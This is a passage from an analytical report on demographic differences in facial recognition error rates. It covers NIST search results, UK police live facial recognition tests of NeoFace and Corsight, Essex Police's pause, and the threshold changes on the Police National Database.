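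NIST contrasts faces with fingerprints and irises, whose false match rates experts widely regard as unrelated to demographic group. In a fingerprint or iris search, the risk of a false match for someone who is not in the gallery depends on the gallery's size, regardless of the demographics of the people in it.

The number of false positives in each group also depends on how often the operator searches for that group. If an operator points its cameras at a neighborhood where one group predominates, that group will have more false positives in total, even if the FPIR is the same for every group.

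### Results for searches

NIST's current results for searches range from fairly even across groups to extremely uneven, depending on the algorithm. The table below gives the FPIR for false matches with someone of the same sex and region. NIST plots 38 algorithms in one crowded chart, so the names in the table are probably, but not certainly, matched to the right results, and the percentages are approximate.

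| Algorithm | Lowest FPIR of the eight groups | Highest FPIR | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| idemia_010 | 0.06% | 0.5% | 8 |
| nec_008 | 0.08% | 3% | 40 |
| paravision_012 | 0.06% | 4% | 60 |
| innovatrics_009 | 0.08% | 13% | 160 |
| recognito_001 | 0.06% | 40% | 600 |

Eastern European men have the lowest rate in every row. East Asian women have the highest, except with idemia_010, where South Asian and West African women tie for the highest. NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that about 2 in 1,000 searches for Eastern European women return a false match. An operator who tested only on these women would therefore find nearly the same rate for all five algorithms. Among East Asian women, recognito_001 would return a false match in two out of five searches.

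The Chinese exception also seems to persist. The algorithm megvii_003, from the Chinese developer Megvii, appears to have an FPIR of about 0.25 percent for East Asian women, close to its rate for Eastern European women. Its rate for South Asian women appears to be about 5 percent, which would mean that the errors have shifted to another group.

Each FPIR depends partly on the makeup of NIST's gallery, which contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and only 10,675 West African women. NIST cites one result in which the FPIR for East Asian women is about 200 times that for Eastern European women, and one in which the FPIR for West African women is about 19 times that for Eastern European women. Dividing each FPIR by the number of gallery faces from the same group gives an approximate FMR. This adjustment reduces the factor of 200 to about 60 and raises the factor of 19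 to about 50. West African women had a lower FPIR than East Asian women largely because NIST had enrolled so few of them, and they would lose that advantage if a deployer's gallery contained more of them.

NIST also condenses each row into summary measures, one of which divides the highest error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. From the rough figures above, this ratio is about 2 for idemia_010, 6 for nec_008 and 9 for recognito_001. The last two ratios are fairly similar, but the worst-off group faces an FPIR of 3 percent with nec_008 and 40 percent with recognito_001, a difference that a buyer who compares only the summaries would miss.

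### The industry's case

Industry groups read the 2019 study differently than most news coverage did. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argued that the most accurate algorithms showed no significant demographic bias. It pointed out that NIST tests anything a developer submits, including early research projects, and that the worst entries missed up to 99 percent of true matches. An average over all submissions is a poor guide to the product that a police force or an airport would buy.

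ITIF's evidence was that 17 of the best one-to-one algorithms had false negative rates of 0.49 percent or less for Black women and 0.85 percent or less for white men. These figures concern false negatives, whereas NIST's main finding was about false positives. An algorithm can match two photos of the same person as reliably for Black women as for white men and still mistake one Black woman for another more often than one white man for another. At the same threshold, a group whose scores are all higher will tend to have fewer false negatives and more false positives. Verihubs likewise cites NIST's finding that false negative rates vary more between algorithms than between groups, and concludes that choosing a good algorithm matters more than demographic differences, but this conclusion doesn't carry over to false positives.

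The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* argues that the ratio between two groups' false match rates can be large even when both rates are low. It cites an algorithm whose FMR for Black women was ten times that for white men, but still only 0.1 percent. The FMR for Black men was 0.025 percent.

That argument is a good one for unlocking a phone, but it fails for a search because, as NIST says in answer to the same objection, false positive rates grow with the size of the gallery. In a gallery of 1,000 people from the same group, the Association's figures imply an FPIR of about 10 percent for white men, 22 percent for Black men and 63 percent for Black women. An operator would raise the threshold to lower all three rates, but a single threshold would probably still give Black women several times as many false alarms as white men.

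The industry's best evidence comes from NIST. When NIST released the 2019 study, it noted that the search algorithms with the most even error rates also ranked among the most accurate, so a developer doesn't have to give up accuracy to treat groups alike. The current results support this. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) named Idemia among the strongest performers in the search test, and idemia_010 has one of the smaller spreads.

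But accurate algorithms can still distribute their errors unevenly. The same article put NEC near the top, with a miss rate of 0.15 percent at an FPIR of 0.001, and also listed Innovatrics. In March 2026, Biometric Update placed Innovatrics and Paravision among the most accurate developers in the one-to-one test. Yet nec_008 and paravision_012 appear to have forty- to sixtyfold spreads, and innovatrics_011 falsely matches older Nigerian women more than 200 times as often as young Polish men. The rankings may refer to other versions of these vendors' software, which is another reason to look up the row for the exact version on sale. In December 2025, NIST wrote that leading algorithms are very accurate but generally distribute their errors unevenly, with exceptions.

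One benefit of high accuracy is that an algorithm that separates true matches from strangers by a wide margin can use a stricter threshold without missing many more true matches. NIST advises deployers to set the threshold by the group with the highest FPIR. For nec_008, they would raise it until the FPIR for East Asian women fell from about 3 percent to the 0.2 percent that Eastern European women already have. The other groups would then have even fewer false alarms, but the system would miss somewhat more true matches.

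To follow that advice, a deployer needs to know the FPIR of each group in its own gallery. NIST warns that its search table cannot provide those figures, because the table covers a single gallery whose mix of people is unlike most others. NIST recommends that deployers test before deployment and then run bulk searches offline on the system they use.

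## Live facial recognition by British police

British police have come closer than most deployers to following NIST's advice to test a system under local conditions. In live facial recognition, a camera, usually on a van, scans people as they walk past. The software alerts officers when a face's similarity score against someone on a watchlist reaches the threshold. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) and South Wales Police both use NeoFace, made by the Japanese company NEC. At the end of 2021, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, won a contract to test NeoFace with the forces' own cameras and custody photos.

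### The test in London and Cardiff

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) uses data collected alongside five real deployments in the summer of 2022, four in central London and one in Cardiff. According to NPL's later reports, there were 401 participants, mostly extras from acting agencies, plus police cadets aged 12 to 18. Each participant walked past the cameras about ten times in the ordinary crowd, and staff scanned the barcode on their badge after every pass. The watchlists used on those days excluded the participants to avoid interrupting the police operation.

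The team later replayed the video through NeoFace with different watchlists. To measure the hit rate, they put the participants on the watchlist along with about 180,000 custody photos from the Met's records. To measure false alerts, they took the participants off, so any match for a participant had to be wrong. The custody photos came in equal numbers from Asian, Black and white men and women. Each measurement used about 4,000 passes.

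This is much better evidence than either side had in the Rekognition dispute, because it gives hits and false alerts at the same thresholds, for each group, on police cameras. The hit rates are probably higher than they would be in real deployments, because staff told participants not to look down at their phones and photographed them within a day or two of their walks, whereas a wanted person's custody photo may be years old. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) has since reused the dataset to test software from Cognitec and, in a parallel 2025 study, from Idemia.

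### Results at each threshold

| NeoFace threshold | Hit rate | FPIR, watchlist of 178,000 | Estimated FPIR, watchlist of 10,000 | Asian, Black and white people falsely matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | under 1 in 25,000 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | under 1 in 25,000 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 1 in 7,000 | 2, 4, 0 |
| 0.60, looser face detection | 89% | 0.30% | 1 in 6,000 | 4, 3, 0 |
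| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 1 in 3,700 | 4, 11, 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 1 in 1,500 | 8, 22, 3 |

Mansfield's main results are for NeoFace's default threshold of 0.60, where he found a hit rate of 89 percent and about 1 false alert per 6,000 people with a watchlist of 10,000. He found no significant difference between ethnic groups or sexes there. At 0.58 and 0.56, significantly more Black participants had false matches, and at 0.64 no one had any. He recommended a threshold of 0.60 or above where operations allow it.

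The 1 in 6,000 figure is an estimate. The team counted 12 false alerts in 4,000 passes against the large watchlist, then divided that rate by 17.8, because a low false positive identification rate (FPIR) rises roughly in proportion to the size of the watchlist.

The two rows for 0.60 differ only in how strictly the software selected faces to compare in the London footage. The team loosened those settings after seeing the first results, which raised the hit rate but let in poorer images that were more likely to match falsely. Every row in the table includes a similar adjustment for Cardiff, where extreme heat had disabled the original cameras and the replacement captured smaller faces. The 89 percent is a little optimistic because the team adjusted the system on the same footage it used to measure performance. A deployer can also alter both error rates through the face-selection settings,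 without changing the threshold.

The Met ran its 2016 to 2019 London trials at a threshold of 0.55, using earlier versions of NeoFace. Mansfield puts their average hit rate at about 72 percent and their false positive identification rate (FPIR) at about 1 in 1,000, with watchlists of only 2,000 to 4,000. The newer software performed far better, but he did not test it at 0.55.

No threshold separated all the correct matches from all the wrong ones, even with good still photos. NeoFace always ranked the right person first in searches with stills, but 13 of about 4,000 correct matches scored below 0.653, the highest score for a pair of photos showing different people (excluding one pair of identical twins). Typical causes of these low scores were reflections in glasses and shadows over the eyes.

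### Too few errors to compare

At a threshold of 0.60, with the looser settings, NeoFace falsely matched seven participants: four Asian, three Black and none white. Mansfield found no statistically significant imbalance, meaning that chance could plausibly have produced this split even if every group faced the same risk. However, seven people are too few to show that the risks are the same.

Whether the imbalance is statistically significant also depends on the choice of test. White participants made 45 percent of the passes. If everyone faced the same risk, the probability that none of the seven would be white is 0.55 to the seventh power, or about 1.5 percent, which is significant. This comparison is somewhat weaker evidence because it was chosen after seeing the counts, but results at lower thresholds show the same pattern. At a threshold of 0.56, NeoFace falsely matched about 20 percent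 of the Black participants, 8 percent of the Asian participants and fewer than 2 percent of the white participants.

The most likely explanation is that NeoFace gives higher scores to pairs of Black or Asian strangers whatever the threshold, but at 0.60 too few of those pairs reach it for a study of 400 people to detect the difference. Mansfield similarly writes that if a deployer's settings allow more false alerts, these will probably fall disproportionately on Black and Asian people.

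He also estimated each group's FPIR for a watchlist of 10,000 with the same demographic mix as the people the Met arrests. At a threshold of 0.60, the FPIR was between 1 in 4,300 and 1 in 4,700 for Black men, Black women and Asian men, and below 1 in 10,000 for everyone else. At 0.56, it was 1 in 920 for Black women. A higher threshold helps Black Londoners mainly by making false alerts rare for everybody, and they may still receive most of the remaining false alerts.

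Under one of Mansfield's criteria, a system counts as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. A system is therefore more likely to pass in a smaller study, because even a large difference is less likely to reach significance with fewer participants.

The absence of false alerts at 0.64 is also limited evidence. If the 4,000 passes were independent, the 3/*n* rule would put the FPIR below 0.075 percent, or about 1 in 24,000 after scaling to a watchlist of 10,000, which is close to Mansfield's figure. But the same person tends to set off false alerts repeatedly. Treating the 400 or so people as the sample, rather than their passes, raises the scaled bound to about 1 in 2,400.

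### Corsight at 55

Essex Police uses different software, from the Israeli company Corsight, with a threshold of 55 on a scale from 1 to 100. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested this software on the 2022 footage and watchlists.

| Corsight threshold | Hit rate | False alerts | People who set them off | Estimated FPIR, watchlist of 18,000 |
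|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 48 | 27 | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 92% | 21 | 10 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89% | 7 | 3 | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 87% | 2 | 1 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83% | 0 | 0 | under 1 in 20,000 |

Corsight set to 55 performs much like NeoFace set to 0.60, with the same hit rate and somewhat fewer false alerts. Essex's documents sometimes write the Corsight setting as ".55", but it is not equivalent to 0.55 on NeoFace. Even at 0.56, NeoFace's false positive identification rate (FPIR) was nearly seven times Corsight's at 55.

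NPL found no significant difference between groups in false alerts at a threshold of 55, and classed the software as equitable at that setting. But only three people had set off false alerts: an Asian man, a Black man and a Black woman. The group averages imply that the woman set off five of the seven alerts, because the software falsely matched her on about half of her walks. With only three people, a simple comparison of white and non-white participants could not have reached significance, however unequal the software was. NPL acknowledges that there were too few alerts to reveal a difference.

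At 50 the difference became significant. Black women had an FPIR of 2.67 percent against the full watchlist, while no white participant had a false alert. Under NPL's scheme, whether that makes the software inequitable depends on the size of the watchlist. National guidance from the College of Policing suggests an FPIR below 1 in 1,000 in most operations. With 18,000 faces on the watchlist, the estimate for Black women is about 1 in 375, which is above the suggested rate. With 1,800 faces it falls to about 1 in 3,700, which meets the guidance, although Black women are still at far greater risk of a false alert than white people.

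By the same calculation, 55 looks less secure than NPL's verdict suggests. With 18,000 faces, the estimate for Black women at 55 is about 1 in 1,200, just within the limit. That estimate is based on that one woman, and its standard error is as large as the estimate itself, so the true rate could easily be above 1 in 1,000.

### Why Essex paused

Jennings (2026) explains in *Equality impact assessment* how the force arrived at 55. Corsight supplied bias results from a 2022 NIST test in which false match rates ranged only from 1 in 2,000 for white women to about 1 in 900 for Black women. But these rates apply at a threshold far too loose for live use. At 1 in 900, a search for a Black woman in a watchlist of 2,000 other Black women would return a false match about nine times in ten. The results were therefore weak evidence of whether the software would treat groups alike at a usable threshold.

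The force also ran its own trial in July 2024, with police officers as subjects, and saw no false positives at a threshold of 45. Its Authorising Officer, the role Jennings holds, chose the stricter 55. The first false positive came in October 2024 from a thumbnail image on the watchlist, and Corsight reconfigured the software to reject such images.

Three more false alerts followed within nine days in August 2025. One came from a tiny image file that the software should have rejected, and one had a score of 55.19, just over the threshold. In the third, the software matched a side-on photo of a missing child to a passer-by with a score of 75.46. In NPL's test, which used front-facing custody photos, no false alert scored above 61. The force had little chance of preventing the third match by raising the threshold, because a threshold that high would have caused many more misses.

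Essex stopped deployments on August 26. Jennings attributes the pause both to these false positives and to a University of Cambridge study that found a racial difference in hits. The public learned of the pause in March 2026 from the data protection regulator, the ICO, whose *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) cites "potential accuracy and bias risks". A police spokesperson gave potential bias as the reason, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*.

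The Cambridge researchers had tested the system at one of the force's deployments. They found that it recognized only about half of the people on the watchlist, according to *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*, a report by the local radio station Vibe 107.6. The two evaluations differ in design as well as results.

| | Cambridge | NPL |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 188 actors | 401 extras and cadets |
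| Setting | An Essex deployment, February 2025 | Recorded video from London and Cardiff, 2022 |
| Hit rate at 55 | About half | 89% |
| Hits by ethnicity | About 10 more per 100 for Black than for white people | 91% for Black and 88% for white people, not significant |
| False alerts by ethnicity | No difference | No significant difference at 55, significant at 50 and below |
| Lowering the threshold | Safe | Not equitable at 50 with 18,000 on the watchlist |

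The studies' results on hit rates by ethnicity differ less than their conclusions suggest. NPL also found a higher hit rate for Black men (94 percent) than for white men (86 percent). It notes that more Black participants attended on the day the system worked best, which explains part of the gap.

The studies reach different conclusions about lowering the threshold largely because NPL used a very large watchlist to provoke errors. At the false-alert rate NPL forecasts for Essex's usual watchlist of about 2,000, the 188 actors would each have had to walk past about 270 times to produce one false alert between them. A study of that size could easily produce no false alerts at thresholds below 55, making a lower setting appear safe.

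The gap between 89 percent and about half is harder to explain. NPL's hit rate varied between 84 and 93 percent across its five deployments because of conditions alone, so differences in cameras, crowds and lighting could account for some of the gap. The two teams may also have used different rules for counting chances to recognize someone. A force that relied on NPL's figure could expect to find nearly nine in ten wanted people who passed its cameras, but the test on its own equipment found about five in ten.

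Corsight says it has since reduced the difference in hit rates, and by March 2026 the force was ready to resume deployments, according to Big Brother Watch's *Essex Police to resume deploying facial recognition following bias risks* (2026). Jennings dates NPL's testing to May 2025. If Corsight made its changes after that, neither study measured the software Essex planned to use next.

### Alerts in the street

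Police logs cover far more people than any trial. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every deployment from January 6 to October 16, all at a threshold of 0.64 and with watchlists of roughly 15,000 to 19,000. The entries total 17 confirmed false alerts among about 4.65 million faces, or 1 in 270,000. The Met also logged about 50 alerts as true but unconfirmed. Even if all of these were false, the rate would be only about 1 in 70,000.

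These numbers are good evidence that false alerts are rare at 0.64. They are much less informative about misses, because nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past without an alert. The best available figure is still the 79 percent hit rate from Mansfield's test, where about one in five passes by listed people went undetected, even with fresh photos.

The Met's false alert rate is also far below the national guideline of 1 in 1,000, but that guideline is very lenient for crowds of this size. At that rate, the Met would have had about 4,650 false alerts in the same period. It logged about 2,900 alerts in total, nearly all of them true, so at the guideline rate most alerts would have been wrong.

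A trial by the British Transport Police shows how much the share of correct alerts also depends on who walks past the cameras. The cameras scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The false alert rate was close to the Met's, even though the trial's only alert was wrong and fewer than 1 in 100 alerts in the Met's log were confirmed as wrong.

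Essex Police logged 4 false positives among 2.59 million faces, compared with about 50 expected from NPL's rates. NPL's test used a deliberately balanced watchlist and a large share of Black participants, both of which would have raised the expected number. The force may also have counted only some of its errors. It recorded the October 2024 case as a false positive after officers had approached the wrong person. If it counts only such cases, its total would omit alerts that an operator dismissed on the screen.

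The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that live facial recognition led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, the period covered by the force's latest annual report. There were 10 false alerts among more than three million faces, and 8 of them involved Black people. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* quotes the force as saying that any demographic imbalances were "not statistically significant" and that the sample was very small.

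Eight out of 10 is a lopsided result, though the sample is small, and its statistical significance depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If the share was 30 percent and everyone ran the same risk, a result at least this uneven would occur about once in 600 times. At 40 percent, it would occur about once in 80 times. The probability would exceed the usual 5 percent threshold for significance only if nearly half of the people scanned were Black. Black people made up about 13.5 percent of London's population in the 2021 census, although the share is higher in some places where the Met deploys its cameras.

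The force's statement is therefore hard to accept without the figures behind it. Even a significant imbalance would not prove that the algorithm is at fault, because a watchlist with many Black people on it also raises the risk for Black passers-by. The harm was also limited, affecting 8 people in a year of scanning, none of whom the police arrested.

### Who sets the number

In Essex, a police officer known as the Authorising Officer sets the threshold. The vendor supplies the software, NPL measures its performance, and the College of Policing suggests a limit on false alerts. Jennings calls that limit a "national and legal requirement", a stronger description than NPL's. The Met runs NeoFace at a stricter threshold than NEC's default of 0.60. It publishes the threshold for every deployment in its log, so outsiders can at least see whether it changes.

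They should also monitor the size of the watchlist. When Mansfield wrote his report, every Met deployment had used a watchlist of fewer than 10,000 faces. By October 2026, the usual size was about 18,500. Under the simple formula for searches, this increase nearly doubles the false alert rate at the same threshold.

Before revising its assessment, Essex asked Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, whether it should change its threshold from 55. He advised against going higher, because the system would miss more offenders. He said the force could go down to 51, but that a gain of 1.7 percent in identifications was not necessarily worth 0.23 percent more false alarms.

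Those two percentages are hard to weigh against each other because the first applies to the few people on the watchlist who walk past, and the second to everyone else. The second also appears to come from NPL's watchlist of 180,000, about 90 times as long as the one Essex normally uses. Across Essex's deployments so far, a threshold of 51 would have produced about 7 more correct identifications and, at NPL's rates, about 66 more false alerts. If false alerts fell as far short of the forecast as they did at 55, there would have been only about 5 instead of 66. The decision depends on which estimate of false alerts is right, and Essex could find out by replaying its own footage at 51, as it did at 40 after its first false positive.

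Taylor advised against going below 50 unless there was an exceptional operational need to find as many people as possible. A search for a missing child could be such a case, but the family may supply the photo, and NPL's error rates apply only to front-facing custody photos.

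## The search threshold of the UK Police National Database

British police also use face recognition after a crime, to identify people in CCTV stills, doorbell videos or social media posts. Forces across the UK can run these retrospective searches on the Police National Database (PND), a shared intelligence system, using Cognitec software supplied by the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the software reports that forces run around 25,000 searches a month against about 19 million custody photos. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, gives a lower figure of over 16.5 million facial records.

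The threshold and the maximum list length control which candidates a search returns. A false match in a retrospective search can make a suspect of someone whose custody photo is in the database but who had nothing to do with the crime. It does not directly harm the unknown person in the CCTV still. With live cameras, by contrast, a false alert affects the passer-by.

### Cognitec's results by group

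The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the version of Cognitec's software that the PND uses. The probes were the still photos from NPL's 2022 test of NeoFace: custody-style portraits, selfies, and photos from phones and ordinary cameras. NPL ran 3,513 searches for people who had another photo in a gallery of about 180,000 images, and 3,914 searches for people who did not.

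With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. Because a search without a threshold always returns someone, NPL also measured the hit rate (TPIR) and the false positive identification rate (FPIR) at five thresholds. The hit rates were:

| Threshold | Everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 90.1% | 83.0% | 92.1% | 90.5% |
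| 0.85 | 97.4% | 98.0% | 95.3% | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 99.4% | 98.9% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 99.3% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

The FPIRs differed much more between groups:

| Threshold | Everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
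| 0.80 | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the overall FPIR was 2.7 percent, but the rate varied widely between demographic groups. It was 9.9 percent for Black women and 0.1 percent for white women. Race alone doesn't explain this gap, since the rate for Black men was only 0.4 percent. The rate was also higher for participants in their twenties (5.2 percent) than for those over 41 (0.1 percent).

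The false match rate for Black women was almost 100 times the rate for white women, but this ratio is imprecise. The standard error for Black women is 2.6 percentage points, so their true rate could plausibly be between 5 and 15 percent. The standard error for white women is as large as their rate, which suggests that a single participant accounted for all of their false matches. Even so, NPL found that the difference between white participants and the other two groups was far too large to be due to chance.

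The ratio also depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.7, Black women had only about five times the FPIR of white women, but nearly three-quarters of searches for Black women who were not in the database still returned a candidate. Raising the threshold increases the ratio but reduces false positives in every group, so a police force that chose its threshold to minimize the ratio would produce more false positives for everyone.

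At 0.9 the false positives disappeared, but the hit rates diverged. The software found 99.0 percent of Asian men and only 83.0 percent of Black men. A miss usually does little harm to the person the police are looking for, but it harms the victim, whose case may go unsolved.

On these photographs, 0.85 looks like a good compromise. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 cuts the FPIR for Black women from 9.9 to 1.2 percent and lowers the overall hit rate by only 1.6 percentage points. At 0.85, too few false positives occurred for NPL to establish any difference between groups.

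### How many lists contain the right person

The share of lists that contain the right person also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of people searched for who are in the database. Nobody has published that number. Suppose, for illustration, that police run 1,000 searches for each group at a threshold of 0.8, and that 300 of the 1,000 people searched for in each group are in the database.

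For Black women, the software finds 99.4 percent of the 300 who are in the database, which gives 298 lists that include the right person. It also returns someone in 9.9 percent of the 700 searches for women who are not in the database, which gives another 69 lists. About 19 percent of all the lists therefore don't include the woman being searched for.

| Group | Lists with the right person | Lists without | Share without |
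|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 298 | 69 | 19% |
| Black men | 297 | 3 | 0.9% |
| White women | 296 | 0.7 | 0.2% |
| White men | 296 | 0 | 0% |

An officer who has learned from hundreds of searches for white men that a list nearly always contains the right person would trust a list for a Black woman far too much. If only 100 of each 1,000 people were in the database, 47 percent of the lists for Black women would be wrong, compared with 0.9 percent of those for white women. At a threshold of 0.7, with 300 of each 1,000 in the database, 63 percent of the lists for Black women and 26 percent of those for white women would be wrong.

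NPL also estimated who would appear on the lists of wrong candidates if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would be 9 percent of the top-ranked wrong candidates, although they account for about 1 percent of the arrests in NPL's figures. White men would be 29 percent of the top-ranked wrong candidates and account for 69 percent of the arrests. Part of this difference comes from NPL's gallery, which contained equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. NPL concluded that the mix of people police search for can affect the balance of these lists more than the algorithm's bias does.

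### How police chiefs raised the threshold and lowered it again

The Home Office had NPL's draft findings in March 2024, according to *Police*, a Home Office minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026). Ministers learned of the bias that October. NPL delivered its final report in April 2025, but the Home Office did not publish it until December 2025.

In between, the police changed the setting twice. Wilding and Boffey describe the changes in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces. Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. The NPCC ordered a higher threshold, which according to its documents greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned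 a possible match also fell, from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit, and the NPCC reversed the change the following month.

The share of searches that returned a list, whether or not the right person was on it, fell from 56 to 14 percent. Very different situations could produce the same fall, so it does not necessarily mean that the software lost three-quarters of its value.

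Suppose that 15 percent of the people being searched for are in the database, and that the old threshold had an FPIR of 48 percent. Then 1,000 searches would return about 150 lists that include the person sought and 408 that do not, so 56 percent of searches would return a list. If the new threshold had the hit rate and FPIR that NPL measured at 0.9, the same searches would return 138 lists, all of which include the person sought. Police would have received 408 fewer wrong lists and made 12 fewer identifications.

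Suppose instead that in every 1,000 searches, 600 of the people are in the database, but most of the probes are poor CCTV stills on which even true matches score low. Police find 560 of the 600 at the old threshold and 140 at the new one, with no false candidates at either setting. The percentages are again 56 and 14, but this time police lose 420 identifications because of the change.

The truth probably lies between these extremes. Figures from Scotland suggest that many of the old lists were wrong or useless. A review by the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner counted 57 positive matches or leads from the 3,813 PND searches that Police Scotland ran in 2023–24, or 1.5 percent. If 56 percent of those searches returned lists, as they did nationally, more than 2,000 lists produced 57 matches or leads. However, police may not have recorded every success, and reviewers may have rejected some correct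 candidates.

The forces' complaints are some evidence that the candidates they lost included correct ones, since officers would have had less reason to object to losing only wrong ones. However, an officer who values a steady supply of leads may never find out how many were wrong.

The NPCC could have better judged the higher threshold by comparing confirmed identifications per 1,000 searches before and after the change, or by rerunning the same probe images at both settings and asking trained staff to check the candidates that dropped out. Forces ran more than 250,000 retrospective searches in 2024, so a month at the higher threshold would have covered roughly 20,000. Wilding and Boffey report no such comparison, only the number of searches with possible matches and the forces' complaints. This is weak evidence for judging the drawbacks of the higher threshold or the case for removing it.

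Neither the Home Office nor the NPCC would tell the reporters which threshold was in use. The Home Office's *Summary* gives a hit rate of over 99 percent "at the operational setting used by police". In NPL's test, the overall hit rate was 97.4 percent at a threshold of 0.85 and reached 99 percent only at 0.8. The police setting was therefore probably about 0.8 or lower, where at least 9.9 percent of NPL's searches for Black women who were not in the database returned a false match. The *Summary* describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

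More recent figures also suggest a low threshold. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, summarizes an official inspection published in November 2026. It reports that UK police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74 percent returned at least one possible match. The total may include searches of other databases, so the 74 percent is only roughly comparable with the earlier 56 percent. Still, it gives no sign that police have gone back to a threshold close to the one that returned matches in 14 percent of searches.

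### From the test gallery to 19 million photos

NPL's error rates came from a gallery about a hundredth the size of the one police search. Under the simple formula for searches, a gallery of 19 million images would raise the FPIR from 0.2 percent to about 19 percent at a threshold of 0.85, and from 2.7 percent to over 90 percent at 0.8. The last figure is evidently too high, because if police were using 0.8 or less in 2024, nearly every search should have returned someone, yet only 56 percent did.

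One reason is that NPL's gallery contained about 30,000 images from each of six groups, whereas custody photos in the national database presumably follow the pattern of arrests. If they match NPL's arrest figures, about 190,000 of the 19 million images would be of Black women and about 2.5 million of white women. Black women would then have about six times as many potential lookalikes as in the test, and white women more than eighty times as many.

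If only people from the same group falsely match each other, the FPIR at a threshold of 0.8 would rise from 9.9 to about 49 percent for Black women, and from 0.1 to about 8 percent for white women. The gap would shrink from a hundredfold to about sixfold. These numbers are rough, especially for white women, whose test result seems to come from one person. Cognitec's software may also adjust its scores for gallery size, as some search products do. Staff could replace these estimates with measurements by searching the real database for volunteers who have no custody photo and counting how often the software returned someone.

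The larger gallery also weakens the result at 0.9. By the 3/*n* rule, zero false positives in 3,914 independent searches is consistent with an FPIR of up to about 0.08 percent. In a gallery a hundred times as large, that upper limit becomes roughly 8 percent. NPL's searches were also not independent, because about 400 people supplied all the probes.

NPL's test photographs were also better than most CCTV stills. The probes were in focus, with the whole face visible and about 200 pixels between the eyes, although lighting and expression varied and some people wore hats or sunglasses. NPL warns that image quality can change the scores of both true and false matches, so a threshold may need adjusting for each use. If poor stills lower the scores of true matches, a threshold of 0.9 would miss far more of them than the 8 percent it missed in the test. This could explain some of the forces' complaints,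 and it would make the Home Office's figure of over 99 percent too optimistic for most investigations.

### Trained reviewers as the second safeguard

The Home Office's main reply to the findings is that people make every decision. A trained operator compares the candidates with the probe image by eye. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it and considers the other evidence. Results count as intelligence, and police must look for corroboration before acting on them. After NPL's report, the police reissued their training and guidance to remind staff of these checks.

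This is a reasonable way to use an unreliable lead, and it allows a looser threshold than would be acceptable in an automatic system. But NPL did not test the reviewers, so its results cannot show how many wrong candidates they catch. Their task is also hard, because the software selects the faces most similar to the probe from millions, and the reviewer has to tell them apart, often from a poor image.

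Even good reviewers would not remove the difference between groups. Suppose they reject 90 percent of the wrong lists and accept every right one. In the example with 300 of 1,000 people in the database, the wrong lists for Black women fall from 69 to about 7, and those for white women from 0.7 to 0.07. Black women still have about a hundred times as many wrong lists as white women. Reviewers would have to reject 99 percent of the wrong lists for Black women to reduce them to about 0.7, the number for white women before review. The second check by an investigating officer adds less than an independent one would, because the officer knows that a trained colleague has already confirmed the match.

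According to the NPCC documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from PND face searches by November 2025, which is some evidence that the safeguard works. But forces can report only the errors they discover. A wrong match can also lead police to question someone without arresting them, and nobody knows how often this has happened. Several police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, said in a joint statement published by their association (APCC, 2025) that the safeguards had been inadequate and that the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design".

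The government asked the police inspectorate, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), to find out whether the bias had affected anyone. In 2025 the inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches and to check images against the PND before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. Following that advice could change what a threshold means, because forces that search every image they hold, rather than the most promising ones, will probably submit worse photographs and more photographs of people who are not in the database.

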